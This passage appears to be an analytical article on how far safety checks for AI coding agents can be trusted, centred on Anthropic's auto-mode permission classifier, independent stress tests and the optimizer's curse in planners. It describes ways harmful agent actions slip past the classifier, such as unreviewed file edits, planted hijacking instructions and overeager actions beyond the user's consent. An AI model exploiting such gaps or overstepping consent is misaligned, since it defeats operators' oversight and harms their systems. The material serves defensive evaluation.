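|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage allows | 6.6% | 91.5% | 0.07 | 0.07% | 1.8% |
| First stage flags, second stage releases | 10.4% | 8.1% | 1.28 | 1.3% | 24% |
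| Pass by either route | 17% | 99.6% | 0.17 | 0.17% | 4% |
| Blocked | 83% | 0.4% | 208 | 68% | 98% |

If the first stage allows an action, the odds of harm fall to about a fourteenth of what they were before the check. If the first stage flags it and the second stage then releases it, the odds are slightly higher than before the check. The 10.4% is only about five of the 52 actions, so the true ratio for this second route could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 2.7. Even a ratio of 0.6 would be much weaker evidence of safety than the 0.07 for actions the first stage allows. Someone who learns only that an action passed can't tell which route it took. A log that recorded the route would let a reviewer concentrate on the actions the second stage released.

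The last row shows that users learn far more from a block than from a pass. With a prior of 1%, a blocked action is more likely harmful than not. Seeing the classifier stop a few dangerous commands is a good reason to trust its blocks, but not to trust its passes as much.

### How much 52 cases can show

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. Chance alone could easily have produced six or twelve. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for an observed share p in n cases runs between:

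[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With z set to 1.96, the 95% interval for nine misses in 52 runs from about 9% to 30%. The risk left after a pass is then between 2% and 7% with a prior of 20%, and between 0.1% and 0.3% with a prior of 1%.

The 1,000 synthetic cases give a much narrower interval, about 4% to 7%, but it applies only to attempts like the ones Anthropic generated. Neither interval accounts for possible differences between the test cases and the harmful actions an agent will propose in use. Anthropic explains that real cases are scarce because each one requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it.

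A perfect score also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If that rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent harmful test cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so the bound is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

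If auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions, its miss rate could still have been as high as 5.8%. A tester needs about 300 harmful cases without a miss to support a claim that a check misses fewer than 1% of harmful actions, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it misses fewer than 0.1%.

The n in this rule counts only harmful actions that reached the check. Suppose an operator reports 10,000 tool calls in a month with no known incident. If one call in 1,000 was harmful, the check faced ten harmful actions, and catching all ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 26%. (The 3/n shortcut, which is less accurate for small n, gives 30%.) The estimate also assumes that the operator would have noticed a miss.

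A test with zero successful attacks can easily make an agent look safer than the evidence shows. For its August post, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 scenarios ten times each, with planted instructions meant to hijack the agent. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the success rate if all 720 attempts are independent. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, and counting each scenario once raises the bound to about 4%.

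Neither bound measures the classifier's miss rate, because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left the classifier almost nothing to catch. With the permission checks bypassed, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720.

### A stress test in which passes carried almost no information

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests where the goal was clear but the permitted targets were easy to misjudge. They wrote 128 prompts about four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. The prompts varied in how specific the instruction was, how many targets it seemed to cover, and whether it concerned a test or production system.

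For each prompt, a fixed rule listed what the agent was allowed to touch. A request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", for example, authorised job-dev-4812-a but not job-dev-4812-s. An action counted as harmful if it affected anything outside the authorised list. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in isolated containers with mock systems, attempted 253 actions that would change something:

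| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 27 | 115 | 142 |
| Harmless actions | 22 | 89 | 111 |
| Total | 49 | 204 | 253 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the harmful actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the harmless ones. A harmful action was therefore about as likely to pass as a harmless one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.810/0.802, or about 1.01. Harmful actions made up 56.1% of all actions before the check and 56.4% of those that auto mode allowed, about the same share as if four in five actions had been approved at random.

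The effect on whole tasks was correspondingly small. The agent finished 29.7% of the tasks safely with all permission checks off and 32.8% with auto mode on, a gain of about four tasks in 128. Most of the gain came from service restarts, where the safe completion rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4%.

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. The mock systems kept their records in files inside the project folder, so editing a file could cancel a job or delete stored data. Auto mode treated these changes as ordinary project edits. They made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were harmful. The user would have seen them go ahead just as if they had passed a check.

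This coverage gap, which Ji and colleagues call their most consequential finding, matters less to the value of a pass than the classifier's errors on the actions it did review. Among those 160 actions, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. This miss rate is lower, but the likelihood ratio is still about 1.03. On these tasks the classifier could not distinguish an authorised target from an unauthorised one, and reviewing more actions would not have fixed that.

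The overall ratio hides some variation. For job cancellation, 36% of the attempted actions were harmful but only 25% of the allowed ones, a ratio of 0.59. Much of that reduction comes from the unreviewed edits, since 40 of the 42 in this group of tasks happened to be harmless. Two of the other groups had only four harmful or four harmless actions, too few for a separate estimate.

### Why the two miss rates differ

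As far as anyone has reported, Anthropic in March and Ji and colleagues in April tested the same product, but on different sets of actions. The 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test came from employees' ordinary work, and each had struck someone as out of bounds. In their stress test, Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Telling them apart often requires knowing who owns a job or which system it runs on. An agent can learn this from command output, but Anthropic withholds that output from the classifier. The stress test also concentrated on mistakes about the scope of the user's consent, which Anthropic had already identified as the classifier's most common weakness.

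| Test set | Misses | False alarms | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4%, from separate traffic | 0.17 |
| Synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | 5.7% | 0.4%, from separate traffic | 0.06 |
| Ambiguous maintenance tasks, all actions (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% | 19.8% | 1.01 |
| Ambiguous maintenance tasks, reviewed actions only (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% | 31.9% | 1.03 |

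A check's miss rate therefore depends on the workload. It is the average of the check's miss rates on different kinds of harmful action, weighted by how common each kind is. If three quarters of the harmful actions resembled Anthropic's 52 and a quarter resembled the stress test, the overall rate would be 0.75 × 17% + 0.25 × 81%, or 33%. With an even split it would be 49%. An operator whose agents mainly manage shared clusters should expect a higher miss rate, closer to the stress test's, than an operator whose agents write code in a private folder.

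Ji and colleagues make the same point about their own result. They attribute it to the workload and do not claim that it refutes Anthropic's figure. Their test was also limited to one agent model and four kinds of synthetic task, with one run per prompt. A language model labelled the actions, but a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%.

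### The same command with different consequences

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on two other sets of coding tasks. Harm occurred in 14.8% of 682 tasks from a benchmark called SABER, and in 62.7% of 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that hid a damaging action. These percentages aren't miss rates, because they are shares of all tasks, including any in which the agent never proposed anything harmful. The researchers also ran the classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, instead of Anthropic's own, so their results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product customers use.

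The second set isolates the effect of missing information. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to remove old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes the usual command, which runs whatever instructions the project's build file contains. In one project, these instructions delete only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another they delete the source code and its history. The command is the same in both cases, so a check that reads only its text cannot tell the two projects apart.

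Wu and colleagues paired every dangerous task with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. TS-Guard, a guardrail model that reads the request and the session history, blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the corresponding command in 8.8% of the safe twins. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1. A stricter TS-Guard would have blocked more commands of both kinds without making its passes more informative.

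CAPER, the researchers' own system, runs each command in the agent's container with the network disconnected. It gives a language model a short report of what happened, then keeps the result or restores the container to its earlier state. CAPER blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and in 1.0% of the safe twins, so the likelihood ratio of its pass is at most about 0.16. When CAPER replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, with the same agent and the same approving model, the share of hidden-damage tasks that ended in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, that share fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

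In a forecasting version, the approving model read the command and the files it referred to, then predicted the effects. This prevented at least as much harm as observation (3.9% of tasks ended in harm, against 7.8%), but it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. The forecaster could identify possible damage but couldn't rule it out. Running the command resolved the doubt, so the observation check could approve harmless tools with some confidence.

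This is a better result for sandboxes than Zhao and colleagues obtained on office-type tasks, because the damage in the hidden-tool tasks appeared in the container as soon as the command ran. Sandboxes are best at finding that kind of harm. Wu and colleagues also built this benchmark themselves and ran each task once, and a sandbox would still miss harm outside the container. CAPER's instructions to its approving model rightly warn that a run with no network connection and no access to credentials doesn't prove that the command is safe, and the same caution applies to a pass from any sandbox.

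### Anthropic's later changes

Several of the changes made to auto mode since March give the classifier facts it previously lacked. Anthropic explains that the classifier now receives the current state of the repository (the project's files and their recorded history) before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. These additions can make a pass more informative, as CAPER's effects report did, because the check now has different information for a harmful command than for a harmless one.

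Other changes tighten the rules. Sending code or secrets to an outside party now falls under a hard block that a user's request can't override. Organisations can describe their trusted systems and sensitive data in the settings, and there is an option to route all shell commands through the classifier. *Permission modes*, in Anthropic's current documentation, adds that the classifier runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default (it ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March). If Anthropic's server reviews a session's actions but returns no verdict on one of them, Claude Code denies that action.

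Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This result is better evidence of improvement than a gain on familiar attacks would be.

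The 7% can't replace the 17% because it comes from deliberate attacks, and Anthropic warns against reading it as the miss rate on real traffic. The same goes for the 11% of planted commands that auto mode missed in the company's study with 1,053 testers. The August post, which reports these new tests, doesn't repeat the March test on real overeager actions, so it doesn't show how much the 17% has improved.

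The definition of a miss has also changed. In March, Anthropic listed direct pushes to a project's main branch among the actions to block. It now allows ordinary pushes to any branch of the repository the agent is working in, except branches whose names mark them as release or deployment targets. Allowing a push that the March rules would have blocked may now count as a correct pass rather than a miss, even though the push has the same consequences. A company that still considers such a push harmful can add a rule that always requires human approval, and it should count unapproved pushes as misses when it measures the classifier for itself.

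## Choosing the action with the lowest simulated risk

The error rates in the previous section describe a check that judges one proposed action at a time. An agent can also simulate several actions and run the one with the lowest risk score. On average, that score will understate the chosen action's risk, even if the simulator's scores are right on average for every action.

### The optimizer's curse

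Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each option and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error because the analyst's time and money are limited.

Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The analyst's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repeated studies, the estimates for each option would average out to its true value. But the analyst chooses the option with the highest estimate, which is 0.85 on average, and gets zero. In any units, with three equally good options and errors of this kind, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 85% of the errors' standard deviation.

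Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out a short proof that the average shortfall can never be negative. Let b be the option that is truly best and c the option with the highest estimate. Write V for an estimate and μ for a true value. Then:

V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The left-hand inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the right-hand one because no option has a higher estimate than c. The true values alone determine which option is b, so selection doesn't distort b's estimate, and V_b − μ_b averages zero over many repetitions of the study. The average of V_c − μ_c must therefore be zero or more, and it is above zero if errors ever push another option's estimate above b's.

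The proof requires unbiased estimates, but the errors need not be normal or independent. Normality and independence affect only the size of the shortfall.

Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise", for the gap between an estimate and the outcome, from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March. *The Optimizer's Curse* also cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on bias in revenue estimates for investment projects and a 1971 paper by Capen, Clapp and Campbell on competitive bidding. Bidding produces a similar effect called the winner's curse. If contractors bid according to their own cost estimates, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost and may lose money on the contract.

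### The same result for risk

An agent that wants to avoid harm looks for the lowest score, so the inequalities reverse. Let r be an action's true risk, meaning the probability that it causes harm, and s its risk score. If b is the action with the lowest true risk and c the action with the lowest score:

s_c − r_c ≤ s_c − r_b ≤ s_b − r_b

The right-hand side again averages zero, so the chosen action's score is on average at or below its true risk. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the corresponding result that the decision with the lowest estimated cost tends to cost more than estimated.

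The understatement grows with each added candidate, but by less each time. If F(v) is the probability that one error falls below v, the largest of n independent errors falls below v with probability F(v)ⁿ, which determines the average of the largest error. The normal curve is symmetric, so the smallest error is on average as far below zero as the largest is above it. For actions of equal true risk, the lowest score understates the risk by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two candidates, 1.03 with four, 1.54 with ten and 2.51 with a hundred.

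### One familiar action and ten unfamiliar ones

Suppose the agent that has to cut a cloud bill can move some old files to cheaper storage. The company has done this hundreds of times, and the simulator has data from those moves. The true risk is 2%, and the score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The agent also considers deleting one of ten buckets that it has little information about. Each deletion has a true risk of 6%, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

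The scores are unbiased, so a single deletion scores 6% on average. But the lowest of the ten scores averages 6 − 1.54 × 3, or about 1.4%. The familiar action scores about 2%. An agent that picks the action with the lowest score will choose a deletion about 61% of the time, although every deletion is three times as risky as the familiar action.

The result depends heavily on how many unfamiliar actions the agent simulates:

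| Unfamiliar candidates | Chance that the agent chooses one of them | Average true risk of the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 2.4% |
| 3 | 25% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 61% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 93% | 5.7% |
| 100 | over 99% | 6.0% |

Each extra simulation makes the choice worse here, because it adds another chance of badly underestimating a deletion's risk and no chance of finding anything safer than the familiar action. In other cases, a wider search would find a safer option, and that benefit might outweigh the added error. In this example, with ten unfamiliar candidates, an agent that ranks would run an average risk of 4.5%, which is lower than the 5.6% from picking at random but higher than the 2% from sticking to the familiar action.

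Assuming normal errors is a simplification because it allows negative scores, which are impossible. The lowest of the ten scores would be negative about a fifth of the time. Setting negative scores to zero would raise the average lowest score from 1.4% to 1.6% and would hardly change which action the agent chose.

Real errors may also be lopsided, which matters more. Suppose the simulator overlooks the outside users of one in ten unfamiliar buckets and scores those deletions at zero, but scores the rest at 6.7%. The average is still 6%, and the standard deviation of the error is only 2 points. The chance that at least one of ten deletions scores zero is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. In that case the agent would choose a deletion, because zero is lower than the familiar action's 2%. If the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the agent would choose a deletion less than a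 quarter of the time.

*Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (Mahdian, Mao and Wang, 2022) proves that choosing the option with the best observed value can do arbitrarily worse than the best rule available to someone who knows how the errors are distributed but nothing about the true values. This can happen even with two options and unbiased errors, if the errors are lopsided. If every option's error is symmetric, the simple rule's worst-case loss stays within a constant multiple of the best achievable. This guarantee is weak, since the constant proved for any number of options is 57,000.

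### A low estimate and a bad choice

Ranking by score can produce two different problems. The score of the chosen action may be too low, and the agent may have chosen the wrong action. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these problems for companies that run an experiment and adopt the version that performed best. In terms of risk, their identity is:

r_c − s_c = (r_b − s_c) + (r_c − r_b)

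The left-hand side is the understatement, or how far the winning score lies below the chosen action's true risk. The last term is the regret, or how much riskier the chosen action is than the safest one. The remaining term is the difference between the winning score and the lowest true risk among the available actions.

In the example with ten deletions, the winning score averages 0.94% and the chosen action's true risk averages 4.45%, so the score understates the risk by 3.51 points. Of this, 2.45 points are regret, and the other 1.06 are the gap between the winning score and the familiar action's 2% risk. A reviewer needs the full 3.51 points to work out from the winning score how much risk the agent accepted. The regret is more useful to a developer who wants the agent to choose better.

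If the candidates had equal true risks, any choice would be as good as any other, so there would be no regret, but the winning score would still be too low. *The optimizer's curse*, a 2026 post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that the optimizer's decisions aren't necessarily bad, but a naive estimate of their value will be too optimistic. The post's writer had published a paper on the same bias in decision trees with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler.

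An agent's task usually involves many choices, so the understatements of risk add up. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, each time choosing the lowest-scoring of ten actions that all have a true risk of 1%, with independent score errors of 0.5 percentage points. The chosen actions' scores average 0.23%. Combining them suggests about a 4.5% chance of at least one harm, but the real chance is 18%. If the agent had not chosen actions by their scores, the errors would have largely cancelled out.

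The top-ranked action can still be the best choice even though its score is wrong. If the scores are equally reliable and nothing known beforehand distinguishes the candidates, a lower score is always a reason to expect a lower risk, so no other rule would do better on average. Simulations by Berman and colleagues support this. Their experiments compared treatments with equally noisy outcomes, and where the treatments really differed, simply adopting the apparent winner was the best way to limit regret. Correcting the estimates mattered for predicting how well the winner would do.

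When some scores are much less reliable than others, choosing the lowest one favours poorly understood actions. Suppose ten actions have the same true risk, but the typical score error is 0.5 points for five of them and 3 points for the other five. One of the five with larger errors will have the lowest score about 93% of the time. This does no harm if the risks are equal. But an action is often poorly understood because it is rare, and it may be rare because people have learned to avoid it. In that case, ranking by score steers the agent towards actions that experienced people avoid.

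### Simulators that are wrong on average

So far we have assumed that the simulator's scores are unbiased, which is a favorable assumption. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies what happens when it fails. The paper looks at researchers who train a model on past data, use it to find the best way of assigning people to treatments or places, and then use a model to estimate how much the new assignment would help. Of 55 such papers published in *Management Science* over a decade, all but two evaluated their results this way.

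To test the standard method, Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of a real problem, the placement of refugees in cities where they are likely to find work. They designed it so that no placement policy could do better than random assignment. The method still estimated employment gains of about 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% reported in published studies of refugee placement. The published gains may be real even so. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the research teams behind those studies produced new estimates that avoid the problem, and these did support real gains.

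The false gains arose partly from regularisation, which developers of many models use to limit the influence of a few cases. It pulls estimates towards zero where data are sparse. The resulting bias is small across the historical data, so the model can be accurate, stable and well calibrated there. But the bias can become large when an optimiser moves decisions into regions where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues showed that training a separate model for the evaluation doesn't reliably solve this, because the second model can have the same bias.

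A risk simulator may have a similar weakness. If its training records contain few accidents involving an unusual command, it may lean towards predicting that nothing happens, and so understate the risk. In the example, if deletions with a true risk of 6% scored 4% on average, the lowest of the ten scores would fall from about 1.4% to below zero.

### When the effect is small

Selection does little damage if the true risks are far apart compared with the errors. Smith and Winkler examined three options whose true values are evenly spaced, and the results carry over to risk. The original paper contained a simulation error here, which Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures. The spacing and the shortfall below are in standard deviations of the error:

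| Spacing between true values | Average shortfall, as first published | Average shortfall, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction matters because the original figures made the optimizer's curse seem to fade much faster than it does as the options' true values move apart. At a spacing of one standard deviation, the correct shortfall is more than twice the published one. Ben-Haim's notes still reprint the old figures. If an agent's three candidate actions have true risks of 1%, 3% and 5%, and the scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the agent will choose the safest action 92% of the time, and the winning score will be about 0.2 points too low on average. The curse has little effect when the actions' risks are very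 different, as with reading a file and wiping a disk.

Selection also adds less bias if the candidates share the same error. Smith and Winkler considered two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate usually overstates the value. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so choosing between them adds no bias.

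If the errors are normally distributed and every pair of candidates has correlation ρ, the understatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten equally risky candidates, a correlation of 0.75 halves it from 1.54 to 0.77 standard deviations. A simulator might produce such errors if it misjudges one fact that affects every candidate equally, such as how recently the company made a backup. The ranking is then sound, but every score may be badly wrong. If the backup is missing, the agent will correctly identify the least dangerous deletion but be far too confident that it is safe.

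Having few candidates helps too. In the deletion example, the agent made the wrong choice only 9% of the time when it compared one unfamiliar action with the familiar one. But the count should include every action the simulator scored, even those the agent discarded. A log that lists only the final two or three options will understate how much selection took place.

Finally, the curse disappears if the scores properly account for what was known beforehand. Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with a prior, a judgment of how risky such actions usually are, and giving noisier estimates less weight. Each adjusted score is then the average true risk of all the actions that would have produced the same evidence, so picking the lowest one creates no further bias, provided the prior is right. Ben-Haim asks where the prior would come from. For the ten buckets, it would have to come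 from records of similar deletions, which a company may not have.

### Ranking actions and filtering them

Many checks only compare each score with a threshold, without ranking the actions. This filtering also tends to select actions whose risk the simulation underestimates. With a threshold of 3%, one of the unfamiliar deletions would pass about 16% of the time, and the scores of those that passed would average 1.4% although their true risk is 6%. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Meta, where the product experiments that staff select for launch often have overestimated effects.

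Filtering has two advantages over ranking. A filter can reject every candidate, while an agent that only ranks always runs one, even if all of them are dangerous. Also, whether a filter rejects an action doesn't depend on how many others the agent considered. If the agent proposes a single deletion for reasons unrelated to its score, the 16% miss rate applies, and the filter stops the deletion 84% of the time.

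Many systems combine the two methods, so that the agent ranks its options and sends the best one to a filter. The filter adds less protection than it seems to if both steps use the same score. The lowest of the ten deletion scores falls below 3% about 82% of the time, so the filter stops only 18% of the deletions the agent selects. It would stop 84% of these deletions if the agent sent them one by one without ranking them first.

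A published miss rate can't be applied without further testing to an agent that chooses the action with the lowest simulated risk. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, for example, wasn't measured on actions picked for having the lowest risk score among several candidates. The developer should measure misses on the actions the agent ranks safest, and should expect the miss rate to rise as it simulates more options.

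## Longer searches that find errors in a learned world model

In the example with ten buckets, the agent scored a fixed list of actions, and the simulator's errors fell on them at random. A planner builds its own list by proposing some actions, predicting their outcomes, and then proposing more like the ones that scored well. This can lead it to actions that score well only because the simulator is wrong about them, which a fixed list would rarely include. A longer search can therefore make the plan worse while its score keeps improving.

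### How a planner searches

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured this effect in three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. These models learn from recordings of an environment to predict the latent state that follows an action. A latent state is a list of numbers summarising what a camera would see. In the Wall and TwoRoom tasks, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. In Cube, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target. A picture of the desired result defines the goal.

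The main planner in the study is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a probability distribution. Each sequence has 25 actions, in five blocks of five.
2. Predict the state after each block, and measure how far the last predicted state is from the goal. This distance is the predicted cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, and refit the distribution to them so that the next 300 sequences resemble them.
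4. Repeat for 30 rounds, then return the mean of the distribution as the plan.

The planner has then considered 9,000 sequences without trying any of them in the environment.

Choosing the sequences with the lowest predicted cost favours those whose cost the model underestimates. In the early rounds the true costs differ widely, so the planner mostly discards bad sequences. Later the remaining sequences are more alike, and their ranking depends more on the model's error. Tian and colleagues confirmed this on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a single round. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At round 20 only 44% did, so by then the planner was selecting mostly on error.

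### Plans that got worse as the search went on

An adversarial example is an input that someone has optimised until a model gives a confident wrong answer. The paper illustrates this with a mosaic of coloured blocks that an image classifier labels a tabby cat with 0.99 probability. By analogy, Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when executed.

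To find out when plans became adversarial, the researchers executed the planner's current plan after every round, each time from the original starting point. On Wall, the plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. Success also fell on Cube, from 68% at its best to 64% after 30 rounds, and on TwoRoom, from 80% to 77%. With 200 problems per task, these two declines are only about eight and six problems, which could be chance.

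The paper's main measure is the adversarial rate, which is the share of problems that the final plan fails among those that the plan from at least one round solved. The rate for CEM was 52% on Wall, 16% on Cube and 7% on TwoRoom. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six had rates of 8% or less.

The 52% figure somewhat overstates the harm from a longer search. On Wall, 122 of the 148 problems had a successful plan in some round, and the final plans failed on 64 of these. But the best single round solved only about 83 problems and the last solved 58, a net loss of about 25. The planner solved the other lost problems in different rounds, so no single stopping point would have kept all the successes. The figure also leaves out the 26 problems that no round solved, although some of their plans may have been adversarial too.

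The predicted cost gives almost no warning that a plan will fail. Tian and colleagues took the problems that at least one round had solved and tested whether various scores could separate the later plans that failed from those that succeeded. They used a measure that equals 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. Scores that measure how unusual the predictions or actions are did little better, with a maximum of 0.63. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real camera frame.

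### Why average accuracy doesn't protect a planner

Developers usually judge a world model by its validation loss, the average prediction error on recordings held back from training. Those recordings come from the same source as the training data, but the plans a planner considers do not. The planner searches for the lowest predicted cost, so it tends to favour plans whose cost the model greatly underestimates.

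Suppose a model makes such an error on one action sequence in 1,000. These errors would barely affect the results of a test on typical sequences. But 300 random sequences have a 26% chance of including at least one such error, and 9,000 are almost certain to include one. CEM can find these errors faster than random sampling because, after finding one, it draws more candidates nearby.

The Wall failures came from a mistake in the released training data. The images show the agent moving two units per unit of action, but the stored positions show it moving only one. The model learned both rates, and its validation loss looked normal. It underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, and the planner exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues briefly retrained the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52%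 to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%. The same retraining on the uncorrected positions reached only 42% success on a set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction.

A repair to the TwoRoom model gives more direct evidence that a more accurate model is not necessarily safer against exploitation. Recalculating some of the model's internal statistics cut its validation loss by about four fifths, from 0.066 to 0.012, but the adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. That increase is small and may be due to chance, but the repair produced no visible reduction in the rate.

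One defence is to forbid actions outside the range seen in training. This lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where only 3% of the actions had been out of range. The individual actions on Cube were ordinary, but the model mispredicted their combined effect.

More controls give the planner more combinations to search. In *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019) found that a planner did not exploit the model's errors when it had only one control, for swinging up a pole on a moving cart. When it controlled the six joints of a simulated running animal, it easily found plans that scored well in the model but badly when carried out. This happened more strongly with an optimiser that follows the model's gradients (the directions in which the predicted score improves fastest) than with CEM.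 A better optimiser is more likely to find the model's errors, so upgrading the planner without improving the model can lead to worse plans.

One remedy is to train the model on the inputs that a planner's search would lead to. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) points out that world models learn only to predict the next state, which does not specifically train them to guide an optimiser well. It proposes making small changes to recorded states and actions, chosen to increase the prediction error as much as possible, and training the model on the results.

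### How replanning hides the problem

In most benchmarks the agent carries out some actions, observes the result and searches again, so it doesn't have to rely on a single plan. The benchmark reports only whether the whole episode succeeded.

On Wall, the standard protocol also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans deteriorate. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second plan brought the total to 88%. Someone who saw only the 88% figure would have no reason to suspect that a 30-round search succeeds 39% of the time.

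For a robot in a maze, the 88% is the fairer figure, because a robot that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can turn around and try again. An agent that deletes a storage bucket often can't undo the deletion, so the success rate of a single plan is more informative for irreversible actions.

Replanning can add to the problem. Boney and colleagues note that when each search starts from the previous solution, the planner in effect spends more rounds on each action. Whether replanning helps therefore depends on how much error the new observation corrects and how much extra searching replanning adds.

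### The round-trip check

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan contains actions, which should match the movement the world model predicts. Tian and colleagues used this expected match to develop a fix that leaves the world model unchanged.

They trained a small neural network on the recordings to estimate the actions that led from one state to the next. During planning, the network estimates the actions between each pair of consecutive predicted states, and the planner penalises any candidate whose planned actions differ from these estimates. The method is called a "round trip" because it goes from actions to predicted states and back to actions.

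The models in the study predict one state for every five actions, and many sequences of five actions lead to the same state. For example, an agent that moves 3, 1, 2, 2 and 2 units ends up where it would after five moves of 2. The network therefore recovers only the sum of each block of five actions. An earlier method called ACID tries to recover the individual actions, but on TwoRoom it was no more accurate than guessing their average.

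For a plan of five blocks, the mismatch r is the average squared difference between the planned sums and the sums read back:

r(a) = (1/5) × Σ (sum read back for block t − sum planned for block t)²

The planner then minimises ĉ(a) + λ r(a), where ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of plan a and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the actions in a block add up to 10 units to the right, but the network associates the predicted movement with only 6. The squared difference of 16 counts against the plan relative to candidates whose actions fit their predictions.

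The penalty doesn't have to identify every bad plan. It only has to outweigh the advantage that the model wrongly gives to the adversarial one:

λ × [r(adversarial) − r(genuine)] > ĉ(genuine) − ĉ(adversarial)

The table gives the share of problems solved, first with a single search of 30 rounds and then under each benchmark's standard replanning protocol:

| Task | Single search, CEM alone | Single search, with round-trip check | Replanning, CEM alone | Replanning, with round-trip check |
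|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 76% | 88% | 89% |
| Cube | 64% | 79% | 70% | 81% |
| TwoRoom | 77% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

The check added between 0.2% and 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, it reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10% and solved more problems than stopping at the best round (56%) or penalising plans on which five versions of the model disagreed (61%). With a different planner, on JEPA-WM, it raised success on Wall from 56% to 94%. These gains are large for so little added planning time, though the results come from the researchers who designed the check.

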